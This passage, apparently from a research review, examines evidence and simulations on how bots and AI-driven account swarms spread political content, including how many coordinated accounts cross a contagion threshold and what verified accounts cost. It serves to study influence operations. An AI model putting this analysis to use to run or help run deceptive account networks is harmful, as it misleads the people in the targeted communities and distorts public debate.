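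Grčar and colleagues also cite research which found that 1 percent of accounts wrote almost a third of the tweets about the referendum, and that the most active account on each side was a bot. People can produce this kind of concentration too, so it isn't necessarily a sign of automation. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 2,107 of the 664,391 voters in their panel shared 80 percent of the panel's fake news during the 2020 election. These "supersharers" seemed to be retweeting by hand, and they reached about 5 percent of registered voters on the platform. The study can't show whether bots did more or less than this, because the panel included only accounts matched to voters.

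The most detailed evidence on who sees such posts concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran accounts that posed as Americans. Staff wrote the posts for many of these accounts, so the evidence is about coordinated inauthentic behaviour, not bots in particular. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their timelines.

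The researchers estimate that at least 32 million American users were potentially exposed to the Russian accounts in the eight months before the election. But 1 percent of the survey respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the typical respondent's timeline had no posts from Russian accounts. The average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

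Most of the exposure came from retweets by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. By election day, retweets accounted for 75 to 80 percent of it. So the brokers who carried this material to new audiences were mostly ordinary accounts. Their retweets may still have depended on the Russian accounts, which wrote the original posts.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. Strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents, so many of the posts went to people who were already likely to support Trump. The result makes a large effect on the average user unlikely. It is less informative about people with very heavy exposure, because the survey included only 15 of them.

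### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 British election

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reports that, in the 49,331 British cascades described earlier, coordinated accounts reshared posts after an average of 259 minutes, compared with 354 for other accounts. Each of their reshares led directly to an average of 0.61 more reshares, compared with 0.53 for other accounts. Earlier reshares have more time to be copied, so some of this small advantage may come from timing rather than coordination.

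Coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of large ones. The researchers suggest that these accounts help start a cascade but matter little later. The same pattern would also appear if small and large cascades contained similar numbers of coordinated accounts, since five accounts are 25 percent of a cascade of 20 but only 0.5 percent of a cascade of 1,000. Removing the coordinated accounts did not reliably break up a cascade.

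Di Marco and colleagues analysed 4,116 of these cascades and found that in the larger ones, coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10 percent of the influence they could have had from the best positions. This figure makes the accounts look less effective than they were, because the best position is usually the author's, and the dataset includes only posts whose authors were not coordinated. If 60 people reshare directly from the author and six from a coordinated account, the account scores 10 percent, even though it may have had more influence than anyone else who reshared the post.

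### What repeated sharing adds

Newer data from X provide a better comparison. Users there can undo a repost and repost the same post, which puts it back into their followers' timelines. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied this in posts that X had classified as Japanese between April 2025 and March 2026. They tried to match posts that someone had repeatedly reposted in the first hours with posts that had grown in the same way up to then but had no repeats. They found matches for at most about 7 percent of the repeatedly reposted posts, so the results may not hold for the rest. They then compared how many different people had reacted to each matched post after a week.

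They also estimated each reposter's reach from how many people usually reacted after that account reposted something once. This is probably better than counting followers, which *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling! Counterfactual Analysis of Social Media Engagement* (2025) found to be a poor guide to influence. In a further comparison, they matched the repeated posts with posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once.

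The table converts their results into percentages. A positive number means that the repeated posts ended up with a larger audience.

| Comparison | Repeats in first hour | Repeats in first 3 hours | Repeats in first 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched posts, against posts with no repeats | −14% | −34% | −39% |
| Main reposter has low reach | −56% | −59% | −58% |
| Main reposter has high reach | +30% | −4% | −21% |
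| Against a single repost by an account of similar reach | +20% | +2% | −6% |

Repetition probably doesn't drive people away as much as the top two rows suggest. People with small audiences may be more inclined to keep reposting things that aren't catching on. The bottom row partly corrects for this, and most of the difference disappears. Repeated reposts seem to reach the same followers, and the result is consistent with most of them having decided the first time.

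Posts that several accounts had reposted reached audiences roughly 10 to 30 percent larger than those of the posts reposted once. This agrees with the hashtag experiment. But several people are also more likely to promote a post that is already gaining popularity, and Toya and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

The data also leave out every post with fewer than 1,000 reactions, so the study would miss the effect if repetition mostly helps obscure posts get from 20 reactions to 200. The researchers excluded a large set of posts, mostly Chinese-language spam, from the comparison. Automation was probably most common in those posts, so the table is better evidence about persistent users than about networks of bots.

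*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, covers much of that spam. The researchers identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts that mostly posted the same texts as each other. X had suspended 97 percent of them by the time the researchers checked, and half were active for less than about two days. Their posts started 116,532 cascades with at least 1,000 reactions each, with an average of about 4,200 reactions per cascade.

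Most of the reactions in these cascades came from other coordinated accounts, and almost all were within two steps of the original post, so judging the cascades by size alone would overstate their success. About 65 percent ended after one step, compared with 32 percent of those that ordinary Chinese-language users started.

Posts with explicit sexual or illicit-trade vocabulary were an exception, getting around 40 percent of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language population. That is an upper limit on the response from ordinary users, because the outside group could include coordinated accounts that the method missed. Only 0.038 percent of the network's posts made political claims. Ichikawa and colleagues could detect only accounts that repeated the same wording, so their results don't cover AI-driven accounts that write something different each time.

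Even a real increase in visibility may not make a cascade much larger. In a 2023 study cited by Toya and colleagues, Schlessinger and colleagues estimated that appearing among a platform's trending topics causes only a modest number of additional posts.

### Experiments on real platforms

The most direct test would be to have bots reshare a random half of several thousand similar posts, then count how many people reshare each post. None of the studies above did this. Two recent experiments randomly assigned other kinds of social signals, and they got different results.

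In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from an account that either looked human or announced it was a bot. Each award came with either praise or a note that the user had won a lottery. Across 2,442 users, no type of award made people post more over the next 12 hours. Users who won the bot's lottery posted less than those who got no award.

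Users whom the human account praised for moral integrity received more votes on their later posts, but this result disappears after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects. Their bot was also openly automated, while most of the concern is about bots that pass for people.

Donati and Song (2026) found a clearer effect in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, a study of about a million Facebook users. They paid to show users posts by Color of Change, a racial justice organisation. Some users saw no comments under the posts, and others saw two, which were both supportive, both opposing or one of each. Having any comments raised engagement by 13 percent, a small absolute increase from about 5.0 to 5.7 people in every 1,000.

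In one experiment, posts shown with opposing comments drew about 43 percent more reactions, comments and shares than posts shown with no comments, while supportive comments had little effect. Real users had written all of the comments, but two bots that passed for people could presumably do the same. The researchers delivered the posts as advertisements and hid any new comments, so the experiment doesn't show how much further a post would have spread from person to person.

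In a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song found that similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7 percent. Opposing comments therefore increased engagement with the posts but reduced support for their message. Somebody using bots to attack the organisation could benefit even while making its posts more popular. Using bots to add friendly comments would probably have achieved very little.

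## Where do bots do most harm in simulations?

In a simulation, researchers can run the same network with and without bots and record every post each simulated person sees. No experiment on a real platform has done this. In *Agent Based Simulation of Bot Disinformation Maneuvers in Twitter*, Beskow and Carley (2019) give an ethical reason for their simulation, which is that it would be wrong to deliberately manipulate people's beliefs in an experiment.

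A drawback of simulations is that researchers have to decide how the simulated people behave, and those decisions can produce the result. Four models give different results on whether the most harmful bots are those that are well connected or those with well-connected followers, largely because people change for a different reason in each model. All four use simple rules for these changes, although some newer simulations use language models to generate people's behavior.

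### Bots in crowded feeds

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models scarce attention. The standard version of the model has 10,000 people and 1,000 bots. Each person follows three other people, and follows each bot with a fixed probability called infiltration. The bots follow only each other. A person's feed holds the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow.

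At each step, the model picks an account at random. With probability 0.75 the account writes a new post, and otherwise it reshares one from its feed. Either way, the post enters the feeds of the account's followers and replaces the oldest post in each.

Every post in the model has a quality, which stands for things like truth and originality, and a fitness, which is how good it looks. People choose what to reshare in proportion to fitness, so a post with a fitness of 0.6 is three times as likely to be picked as one with 0.2. When a person writes a post, its fitness equals its quality. Bots' posts always have zero quality, but a deception setting can make them look better than people's posts. The main outcome is the average quality of the posts people see in their feeds. The model does not include people's beliefs.

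Quality fell as infiltration rose, with an abrupt drop at about 1 percent. Beyond that point, making the bots' posts more deceptive hardly mattered.

One percent sounds tiny, but with 1,000 bots it means that the average person follows ten bots and only three people. Each bot has just 100 or so followers, yet fewer than one person in 10,000 follows no bots at all. If accounts only wrote new posts and never reshared, the share of a typical feed that came from people would be roughly

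3 / (3 + 1,000γ)

where γ is the infiltration. That is 75 percent when γ is 0.1 percent, 23 percent when it is 1 percent, and 3 percent when it is 10 percent. So the number of bots that people follow could explain much of the drop, and there is no reason to expect a threshold of 1 percent on a real platform, where people follow far more than three others.

The deception setting is also flawed because raising it makes people's posts less fit as well as making the bots' posts fitter. The quality of a person's post equals its fitness, so the average quality of people's posts falls from 0.33 at the lowest setting to 0.08 at the highest. Part of the apparent harm from deception would therefore occur even if nobody followed a bot.

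### Why targeting popular accounts added little

Lou and colleagues also tested whether bots do more harm when their followers are hubs, people who themselves have many followers. They made each person's chance of following a bot proportional to that person's follower count. They kept the bots' average number of followers the same, so only the choice of followers differed. The test used a smaller network of 1,000 people.

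At infiltration of up to 1 percent, bots that targeted hubs did slightly more harm than bots that recruited followers at random, or about the same amount, depending on how much people reshared. Above 1 percent, they did less harm.

The explanation is that feeds become saturated with bot posts. Suppose ten people each follow three others, and the bots can get 30 follows in total. If everyone follows three bots, half of each feed comes from bots. If Hana follows 21 bots and the other nine people follow one each, bots supply 88 percent of her feed but only 25 percent of everyone else's, and the average share falls to 31 percent. Hana's feed has room for only 15 posts, so most of her extra bots displace posts from other bots.

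Hana could make up for this by resharing the bots' posts to her many followers. But in the standard version, three-quarters of her posts are new ones she writes herself, so bot posts would be only a quarter of what her followers got from her even if her feed held nothing else. This is probably why targeting hubs did more harm at low infiltration when the researchers had people reshare three-quarters of the time.

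The result also depends on counting every feed equally. An operator who mainly wants to reach Hana, perhaps because she is a journalist, would still do better to target her.

Low, Fung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Carthago Delenda Est* that picking the best starting accounts makes sense in advertising but is unrealistic for influence operations, because not every influencer is for sale and the operations are often decentralised. In their model, people can also pick up opinions from strangers and are swayed by engagement counts, so an account's followers matter less.

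### What changed in the 2024 version

In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the model around a sample of real Twitter accounts, which fall into two political clusters.

| | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 in an artificial network | 10,006 Twitter accounts |
| Other people each person follows | 3 | About 180 |
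| Bots | 1,000 | About 500 |
| Bots as a share of the accounts a person follows, at 1% infiltration | 77% | 3% |
| The same share at 10% infiltration | 97% | 22% |
| What people prefer to reshare | Posts with high fitness | Appealing, popular and recent posts |
| Link between quality and attractiveness in people's posts | Identical | None |
| Share of activity that is resharing | 25% | 50% |

The new paper does not report a threshold at 1 percent. At 10 percent infiltration, average quality was less than half of what it was without bots, although bots were only 22 percent of the accounts that people followed. Resharing explains some of the extra damage. If people reshare half of the time and pick posts at random, the share x of bot posts in a typical feed is given by

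x = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × x

which makes x about 36 percent. The rest may come from the preference for popular posts. Bots reshare each other, so a person who follows several of them can see the same post from more than one, and the model counts that as popularity.

Truong and colleagues also added flooding, in which bots share a post up to 64 times to make it look popular, and they changed deception so that it affects only the bots' posts. At 1 percent infiltration, the most extreme flooding cut quality to just under 70 percent of its normal level, and the most extreme deception to about 70 percent. The researchers conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic.

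That conclusion comes from comparing people who follow about 50 bots with people who follow about five. Five bots per person were enough to reduce quality by nearly a third if their posts were irresistible. The model does not include costs, so it cannot show whether it is cheaper for an operator to gain ten times as many followers or to write much more appealing posts.

In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), a researcher who worked on a simulation of this kind also calls infiltration by far the most effective tactic, and adds that AI-driven accounts inside a group can create an illusion of broad agreement. They may well have this effect, but the 2024 model does not test for it, because it tracks the quality of posts and not which opinions seem popular.

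In the 2024 version of the simulation, bots did the most harm overall when they recruited followers at random, rather than targeting people with many followers, people who often share misinformation, strong partisans, liberals or conservatives. Targeting one political side protected the other, because the bots' posts circulated within one cluster until they went stale. However, the choice of targets only made a significant difference at high infiltration. The comparison used 10 percent, which gives each bot about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,000, and few real bots would come close to that share.

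When the researchers rewired the network to remove its hubs, it became less vulnerable even to bots that infiltrated it at random. In the original network, people with many followers also tend to follow many accounts, so good posts pile up in their feeds and push each other out. Removing the political clusters made no significant difference, as expected if people in both clusters are equally likely to follow a bot.

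The simulation also records views, which outside researchers can rarely see. Roughly ten times as many people saw a post as reshared it. A tenfold increase in reshares went with about six times as many views for the bots' posts, but fewer than four times as many for people's posts. Reshare counts could therefore understate how much further the bots' most successful posts reach than people's.

### A quiet bot can persuade more people

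In the Lou and Truong models, people who reshare a bot's posts never lose the attention of their own followers. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) assume instead that people listen only to those who resemble them. They find that a more persuasive bot can have less influence overall, because it can change its followers so much that their other contacts stop listening to them.

The model has 144 people arranged in a ring, each linked to the 12 nearest. Everyone holds one of three possible views on each of three subjects. There is one bot, whose views never change, and one of its views is new to everybody else. When two people disagree on a subject and one of them raises it, the other adopts the first person's view with a probability equal to the share of subjects on which they already agree. The probability is therefore two-thirds if they agree on two of the three subjects,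 and zero if they agree on none.

Suppose Finn agrees with Gwen on the first two of three subjects and with the bot on the third, while Gwen and the bot agree on nothing. The bot's new idea concerns the first subject. If Finn adopts it, he and Gwen still agree on the second subject, so she has a one in three chance of adopting the idea each time he raises it. But if Finn also adopts the bot's view on the second subject before he talks to Gwen, he and Gwen will have nothing in common and she will never listen to him. A bot that posts less often gives Finn more time to pass the idea on before that happens.

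Keijzer and Mäs varied both the share of people linked to the bot and the bot's share of all messages from 5 to 95 percent, and ran each simulation until nobody could change any further. Their regression implies that about 94 percent of people end up with the new idea when both shares are lowest, and 56 percent when both are highest.

The number of contacts a bot has, by itself, has a fairly small effect on the total number of converts. When the bot sent 15 percent of messages, going from the fewest contacts to the most raised converts linked to the bot from 5 to 73 percent and cut converts among everyone else from 79 to 4 percent. These figures make sense only as percentages of the whole population. Read that way, the total fell from 84 to 77 percent.

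Even the least successful kind of bot in the regression converts more than half the population, because the bot is the only stubborn agent in the model and there is no time limit. On a real platform, people might lose interest in the subject before a quiet bot's idea spread very far. Keijzer and Mäs repeated the test with several other network structures and with people who message all their contacts at once, and quieter bots generally still did better. But they describe the effect on real platforms as a largely untested hypothesis.

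They also tried linking the bot to either the best-connected or the least-connected people. When the bot was linked to half the population, it made no difference which half. When it was linked to only a twelfth, it did slightly better with the least-connected people, possibly because they belonged to close-knit groups whose members reinforced the idea. This doesn't tell us much about celebrities, because people in these networks had 12 links on average, and about 17 links were enough to put someone in the best-connected twelfth.

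### Bots that work through the feed

Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, study a bot that influences people partly by changing what a recommender system shows them. The model has 100 people with opinions between 0.01 and 0.99, where 0.5 is undecided, and a bot whose opinion is always 0.8. At each step, the recommender shows each person the opinion it predicts they are most likely to engage with. If they do engage, they update their own opinion T using Bayes' rule:

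new T = TO / (TO + (1 − T)(1 − O))

Here O is the opinion they saw, moved most of the way towards 0.5 because people don't fully trust each other. For example, someone with an opinion of 0.6 who sees the bot's 0.8 treats it as 0.56 and moves to about 0.66. If they see another person's 0.6 instead, they still move to about 0.62, so people who agree make each other more extreme.

The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random seed, once with the bot and once without. The bot shifted individuals' opinions by an average of 11 to 15 percentage points. Because agreement reinforces itself, the runs tended to end near one extreme or the other, so an average shift of 12 points could mean that the bot tipped about one run in eight to the opposite extreme and changed little in the rest.

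The paper's title also overstates the result. About two people engaged directly with the bot at each step, or nearly two encounters per person over the 90 steps after the recommender took over. The bot did change the recommender, which learned to put less weight on showing people opinions close to their own. But the runs without the bot also had a recommender, so the comparison can't show how much of the shift came through the recommender and how much people passed on to each other. Runs in which the recommender ignores all data about the bot would help separate the two.

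Every account in this model is connected to every other, so none has a better position. If the mechanism works on real platforms, a bot could use it to gain influence without bridging a structural hole.

### Bots that silence people

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) models changes in whether people say what they think. The model is based on the spiral of silence, a theory that people who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes the minority look even smaller.

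In a simplified example, Finn and Gwen oppose closing a path, Ivo supports it, and each speaks only if at least half of the opinions they hear match their own. Gwen hears Finn and Ivo, so she speaks. When a bot joins Ivo's side, only one of the three opinions Gwen hears matches hers, so she goes quiet. Finn then hears no one who agrees with him, so he goes quiet too. Nobody seems to oppose the closure any more, although Finn and Gwen haven't changed their minds.

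The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019) describes a simulation of 1,000 participants, about evenly split at the start, in which a small number of bots could be enough to tip opinion. The bots' effect depended partly on where they were in the network. The view of the most central participant became the consensus in 60 to 70 percent of runs, which is only modestly above the 50 percent or so expected for a participant picked at random when two opinions are evenly matched.

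### Targeting hubs and using bridges

These tests of position mostly concern well-connected accounts, which are not necessarily bridges. In the gardening example, a bot targets a hub if it gets Hana to follow it, or a bridge if it gets Max to. Hana and Max have almost the same number of links, so the hub strategy in the Lou and Truong models would hardly distinguish between them.

A bot could also be the bridge itself, by resharing the gardeners' posts to the cyclists. The bots in the Lou and Truong models can't do this because they never reshare what people write.

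None of the four models tests bridges directly. The closest is the 2024 comparison between bots that recruit followers at random and bots that target one political side. A bot with random followers reached both clusters and did more harm than a bot that mostly reached one. But this shows the effect of coverage. A liberal bot and a conservative bot that post the same message would also reach both clusters, though neither would look like a broker on a map of the network, because the broker would be their operator, who isn't on the map.

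Truong and colleagues leave the placement of bots within and across communities to future research. The models of complex contagion described earlier test how wide a bridge has to be, but they don't include bots. Beskow and Carley designed their simulation to compare disinformation manoeuvres, so a model like theirs would be well suited to testing bot placement.

A fair test might start with two sets of bots in the same network. In the first set, half of the bots have 40 followers each among the gardeners, and the other half have 40 each among the cyclists. In the second, each bot has 20 followers in each community. Both sets would have the same number of bots, posting equally often, and the same total number of follows in each community.

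The followers in both sets would need to be equally well connected, or the bridging bots might succeed only because more of their followers were hubs. Each person should also follow the same number of bots, since someone who needs two sources would react to overlap between the bots' followers. The bots would need to be able to reshare people's posts, and the main outcome would be the number of posts that start in one community and catch on in the other. If the theory of structural holes is right, bridging bots should have the largest advantage when few other accounts connect the communities, and a smaller one when a recommender already carries posts between them.

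A useful third set would keep each bot in one community but have the operator privately copy posts between them. If those bots did as well as the bridging ones, an operator with several accounts would have little reason to use any of them as a bridge.

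## What do generative models change?

Relaying posts between the gardeners and the cyclists by hand would be a lot of work, because somebody would have to read both communities every day, reword what they found and answer the replies. A generative model can do all of this, which is the main reason to think AI-driven accounts could be more influential brokers than older bots or human operators.

How much generative models increase the influence of automated accounts depends on whether the models make accounts cheaper, more fluent in a community's language and habits, better at long conversations, easier to coordinate and more persuasive. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. It is also unclear how much influence an operator gains by adding more accounts.

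### What limits a human broker

Max can connect the gardeners and the cyclists because he spends time with both. If keeping up with a community takes five hours a week and he has 15 to spare, he can belong to three communities and connect three pairs of them. An automated account that kept up with ten communities could connect 45 pairs, and one that kept up with 20 could connect 190. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of communities, lifting the limit on time could matter more for brokerage than for most other uses of a bot.

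Max also has divided loyalties. If the council proposes a cycle lane through the allotments, the gardeners will expect him to oppose it and the cyclists will expect him to support it. He can keep quiet, leave one of the communities or annoy both. This kind of strain probably limits how many groups a person can belong to, even if they have time for more.

Generative models remove the limit on a broker's time and much of the strain of conflicting loyalties, because software doesn't get tired. But people still have limited time to read, and they still choose whom to trust. If an automated broker told each community what it wanted to hear, members could compare the account's posts and stop trusting it. An operator can avoid this by running a separate account in each community, but each account then has to earn trust from scratch.

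### The cost of a credible account

Fake accounts were already cheap to register. Platforms usually text a code to a phone number before they activate an account, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive one. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports average prices of $0.26 per verification in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. In the study's tests, attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. Even at 21 percent, with no refunds, a price of $0.26 per attempt works out at $1.24 per verified account.

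Established accounts cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) identified 38,253 accounts for sale, with asking prices totaling more than $64 million, an average of almost $1,700 each. A few very expensive accounts may have raised that average, but a more than thousandfold difference in price still suggests that buyers pay mostly for followers and history.

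Generative models save labour, though they don't make phone numbers any cheaper. If a person needs half an hour a day to keep one account convincing, 1,000 accounts take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. With a model writing the posts, one or two people might be enough. However, an account's history still builds up in real time, and real people still have to decide to follow it. Models therefore probably reduce the cost of a credible account much more than the time it takes to establish one.

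### Fluency and conversation

According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how readily AI models assist influence operations, current models can write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at very little cost. This is a big change from earlier bots, which could not tell a complaint from a joke about the same subject.

Generative models' fluency varies between languages, though. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) considers how gaps in the training data for African languages may limit both influence operations and the defences against them. A campaign's posts might read badly in a language with little training data, but detection software might also work badly in that language.

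An account needs more than good grammar to fit into a community. A newcomer who writes flawlessly can still annoy a group of gardeners by asking a question they answered last week. A model could learn many of a community's habits from its old posts, but tests of writing ability don't measure whether long-standing members would accept the account.

An account also has to seem like the same person from month to month. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that AI personas stayed remarkably consistent across contexts, and noted that this might help defenders detect them. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found less consistency over a longer period, in 7 million posts by 32,000 AI agents on Chirper.ai, where every user is an AI agent with a memory. Over time, the agents' posts grew less like their original character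 descriptions and easier to distinguish from human posts.

Both results could be right, since a persona can stay consistent in tests and still drift over months of interaction. But the Chirper posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, and newer models may do better. The agents also talked only to each other, and regular contact with people might keep an account's language more natural.

Long conversations may make automated accounts more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recent research suggesting that people who interact with AI longer and more personally are more likely to find its content persuasive. This could be partly because people who already like what an AI tells them keep talking to it.

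Conversation should be especially useful to a broker, because a cyclist who asks why the allotments matter can get an answer. But it also takes up the cyclist's time. If each useful exchange lasts ten minutes, talking to 1,000 cyclists takes about 167 hours of their time, however many accounts the operator has.

### Several accounts that agree

A simple script can make several accounts share the same post. A generative model also lets the accounts make the same point in different words, so people are less likely to notice that one operator runs them all.

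*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) tested whether several AI agents influence people more than one does. Researchers randomly assigned 93 people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone heard the same arguments, with multiple agents taking turns to present them. People who talked to several agents felt more pressure to agree, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position.

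This is close to the randomised comparison that the hashtag experiment lacked. The participants also knew they were talking to AI, so they had little reason to treat five agents as five independent sources. But each condition had only about 30 people, and they were paid to take part in conversations that averaged about 24 minutes, whereas people on social media can scroll past.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. A single dissenting agent had the smallest effect. The differences were smaller and less consistent for questions about values, which suggests that false agreement may work better for spreading a rumour than for changing someone's politics.

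When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original opinions. Varied wording might avoid this problem, but a swarm of more capable accounts could still provoke the same reaction if people detected the swarm.

AI-driven accounts may not always need to pass for human. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of practitioners in India and Taiwan, reports that obvious use of AI did not make Indian creators' political material less persuasive. But that finding concerns content, and an openly artificial account would presumably be harder to pass off as an independent member of a community.

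### The case for AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) presents the best-known argument that these abilities together create something new. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, and coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

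Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could map a social network, enter vulnerable communities and tailor its messages to each one. It could then introduce the same idea in several communities at once. It would look to the gardeners as if the cyclists had reached the same conclusion independently. People often treat agreement as evidence, so some would adopt the idea and pass it on. Carol made this mistake when she took two bots for independent people, but with generative models the bots can also discuss the product with her.

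The broker in this scenario is again the operator, who doesn't appear on a map of the network. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could work from the edges of a network, where protests and other mobilisation often begin. They also describe the reverse tactic of keeping communities apart by giving each its own version of reality, which would make the operator a *tertius separans*.

The article's evidence is mostly about capabilities that a swarm would use. It cites laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. This is good evidence that models can write convincingly and that people use AI in politics, but it doesn't show that a swarm has fabricated a consensus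 in a real community or that such a consensus would last.

The evidence that swarms could win followers is weaker. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2024 simulation by Truong and colleagues, who set how many people followed each bot. The simulation can therefore show what bots might do once they have followers, but not whether they could get them.

Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions. Schroeder and colleagues see it as an example of the limits of human operators, who are expensive, slow and unable to test many versions of a message. Those limits may partly explain the result, but strong Republicans saw far more of the posts than anyone else, so a faster campaign might have reached the same sympathetic people more often.

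The paper describes the harms as conditional and lists platform design, public scepticism and a return to trusted news outlets as things that could reduce them. Its proposed mechanism is plausible, and the experiments with groups of agents support one step in it. Any estimate of how often the whole sequence would succeed is still a forecast.

### Why distribution may still be the bottleneck

Sceptics agree that AI makes content cheap to produce, but doubt that a lack of content was limiting influence operations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* argues that distribution is the main bottleneck for these operations, and that generative AI does not make it cheaper.

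People read a limited number of posts, so what a campaign gains by using AI to write more depends partly on how much others post. Suppose a user reads 100 of the 1,000 posts available each day, chosen at random, and ten of the 1,000 come from a campaign. She sees one of the campaign's posts on average. If the campaign uses AI to write ten times as much, she sees about nine. If a rival campaign of the same size does the same, she sees slightly fewer from the first campaign and an equal number from its rival. If everyone posts ten times as much, she again sees one on average.

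Trust and followers also take time to build. In the Bluesky study described earlier, accounts new to a feed were at a disadvantage even when their text was identical to a rival's.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions theoretical work and simulations suggesting that distribution costs and the difficulty of persuading people will limit the impact of AI-generated content.

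This is strong evidence that making content easy to produce would not transform elections by itself. It is weaker evidence against an effect from swarms, which would consist of accounts as well as content. The main disagreement is whether AI-driven accounts can build their own audiences. If they can win followers by being helpful or entertaining for months, automating conversation makes content easier to distribute as well as to produce. Automation doesn't help much with distribution if people mostly follow accounts they already know, or if thousands of such accounts compete for the same followers.

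Researchers could test this by measuring how many genuine followers AI-driven and human-run accounts gain for each hour of human work, and whether those numbers fall as more AI-driven accounts join.

### When do more accounts help?

Suppose an operator *can* get followers, and runs several accounts in a community of 10,000 people. The calculation below assumes that:

- each account has 100 followers in the community, chosen at random, and all the accounts share the same post;
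- each member also follows 100 other members at random;
- everyone sees all posts from the accounts they follow, and takes the operator's accounts for separate people;
- in the last column, members have a one-off 5 percent chance of resharing once they have heard from two sources, and never reshare before that.

| Operator's accounts | Members who see the post from at least one of these accounts | Members who see it from at least two of these accounts | Members who hear from at least two sources, including other members |
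|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 490 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 956 | 43 | 95 |
| 20 | 1,821 | 169 | 9,600 |
| 50 | 3,950 | 894 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 6,340 | 2,642 | 9,800 |

If one source is enough, n accounts reach 10,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) people. At first the audience grows almost in proportion to the number of accounts, with ten reaching almost ten times as many people as one, but the gains diminish as the accounts' followers overlap. Going from 50 accounts to 100 increases the audience by only 60 percent.

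If people need to see a post from two sources, overlap between the accounts' audiences is useful. Doubling the accounts from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the number of people who see the post from two of them, because there are about four times as many pairs. These gains also slow eventually.

The last column has a threshold at about 12 accounts. With 11, about 140 members hear from two sources, seven of them reshare, and the post stops spreading. With 12, each round of resharing gives enough other members a second source to keep the post spreading until almost everyone has heard from two, and about 480 members reshare it. Adding even 80 more accounts makes little difference. These are averages, and with so few early resharers, chance would determine the outcome in many cases near the threshold.

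The threshold depends on the community as well as the operator. If members followed 40 others instead of 100, there would be no sudden jump, and 20 accounts would give only about 265 people a second source. With a 5 percent chance of resharing, a jump is possible only if members follow more than about 54 others. Real communities contain cliques, which this calculation ignores.

An operator could instead put each new account in a different community. Without overlap, direct reach would grow in proportion to the number of accounts, but nobody would hear from more than one of them. Cheap accounts make it easier to combine wide reach with repeated exposure, by placing several accounts in each of several communities.

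Sceptics would probably object most to the assumption that every account gets 100 followers. If each new account attracted fewer than the last, all the gains would be smaller, and the operator might never reach the threshold.

### Cascades among AI agents

Simulated AI agents can also produce thresholds. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) ran cascades on networks of 1,000 agents that used Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They told each agent that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare. If an agent declined, they asked again each time another of its contacts shared the post.

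On the two denser types of network, cascades stayed small unless the number of initial sharers passed a threshold, above which they spread to much of the network. Reaching half of the agents took between 56 and 206 initial sharers, depending on the network and the post.

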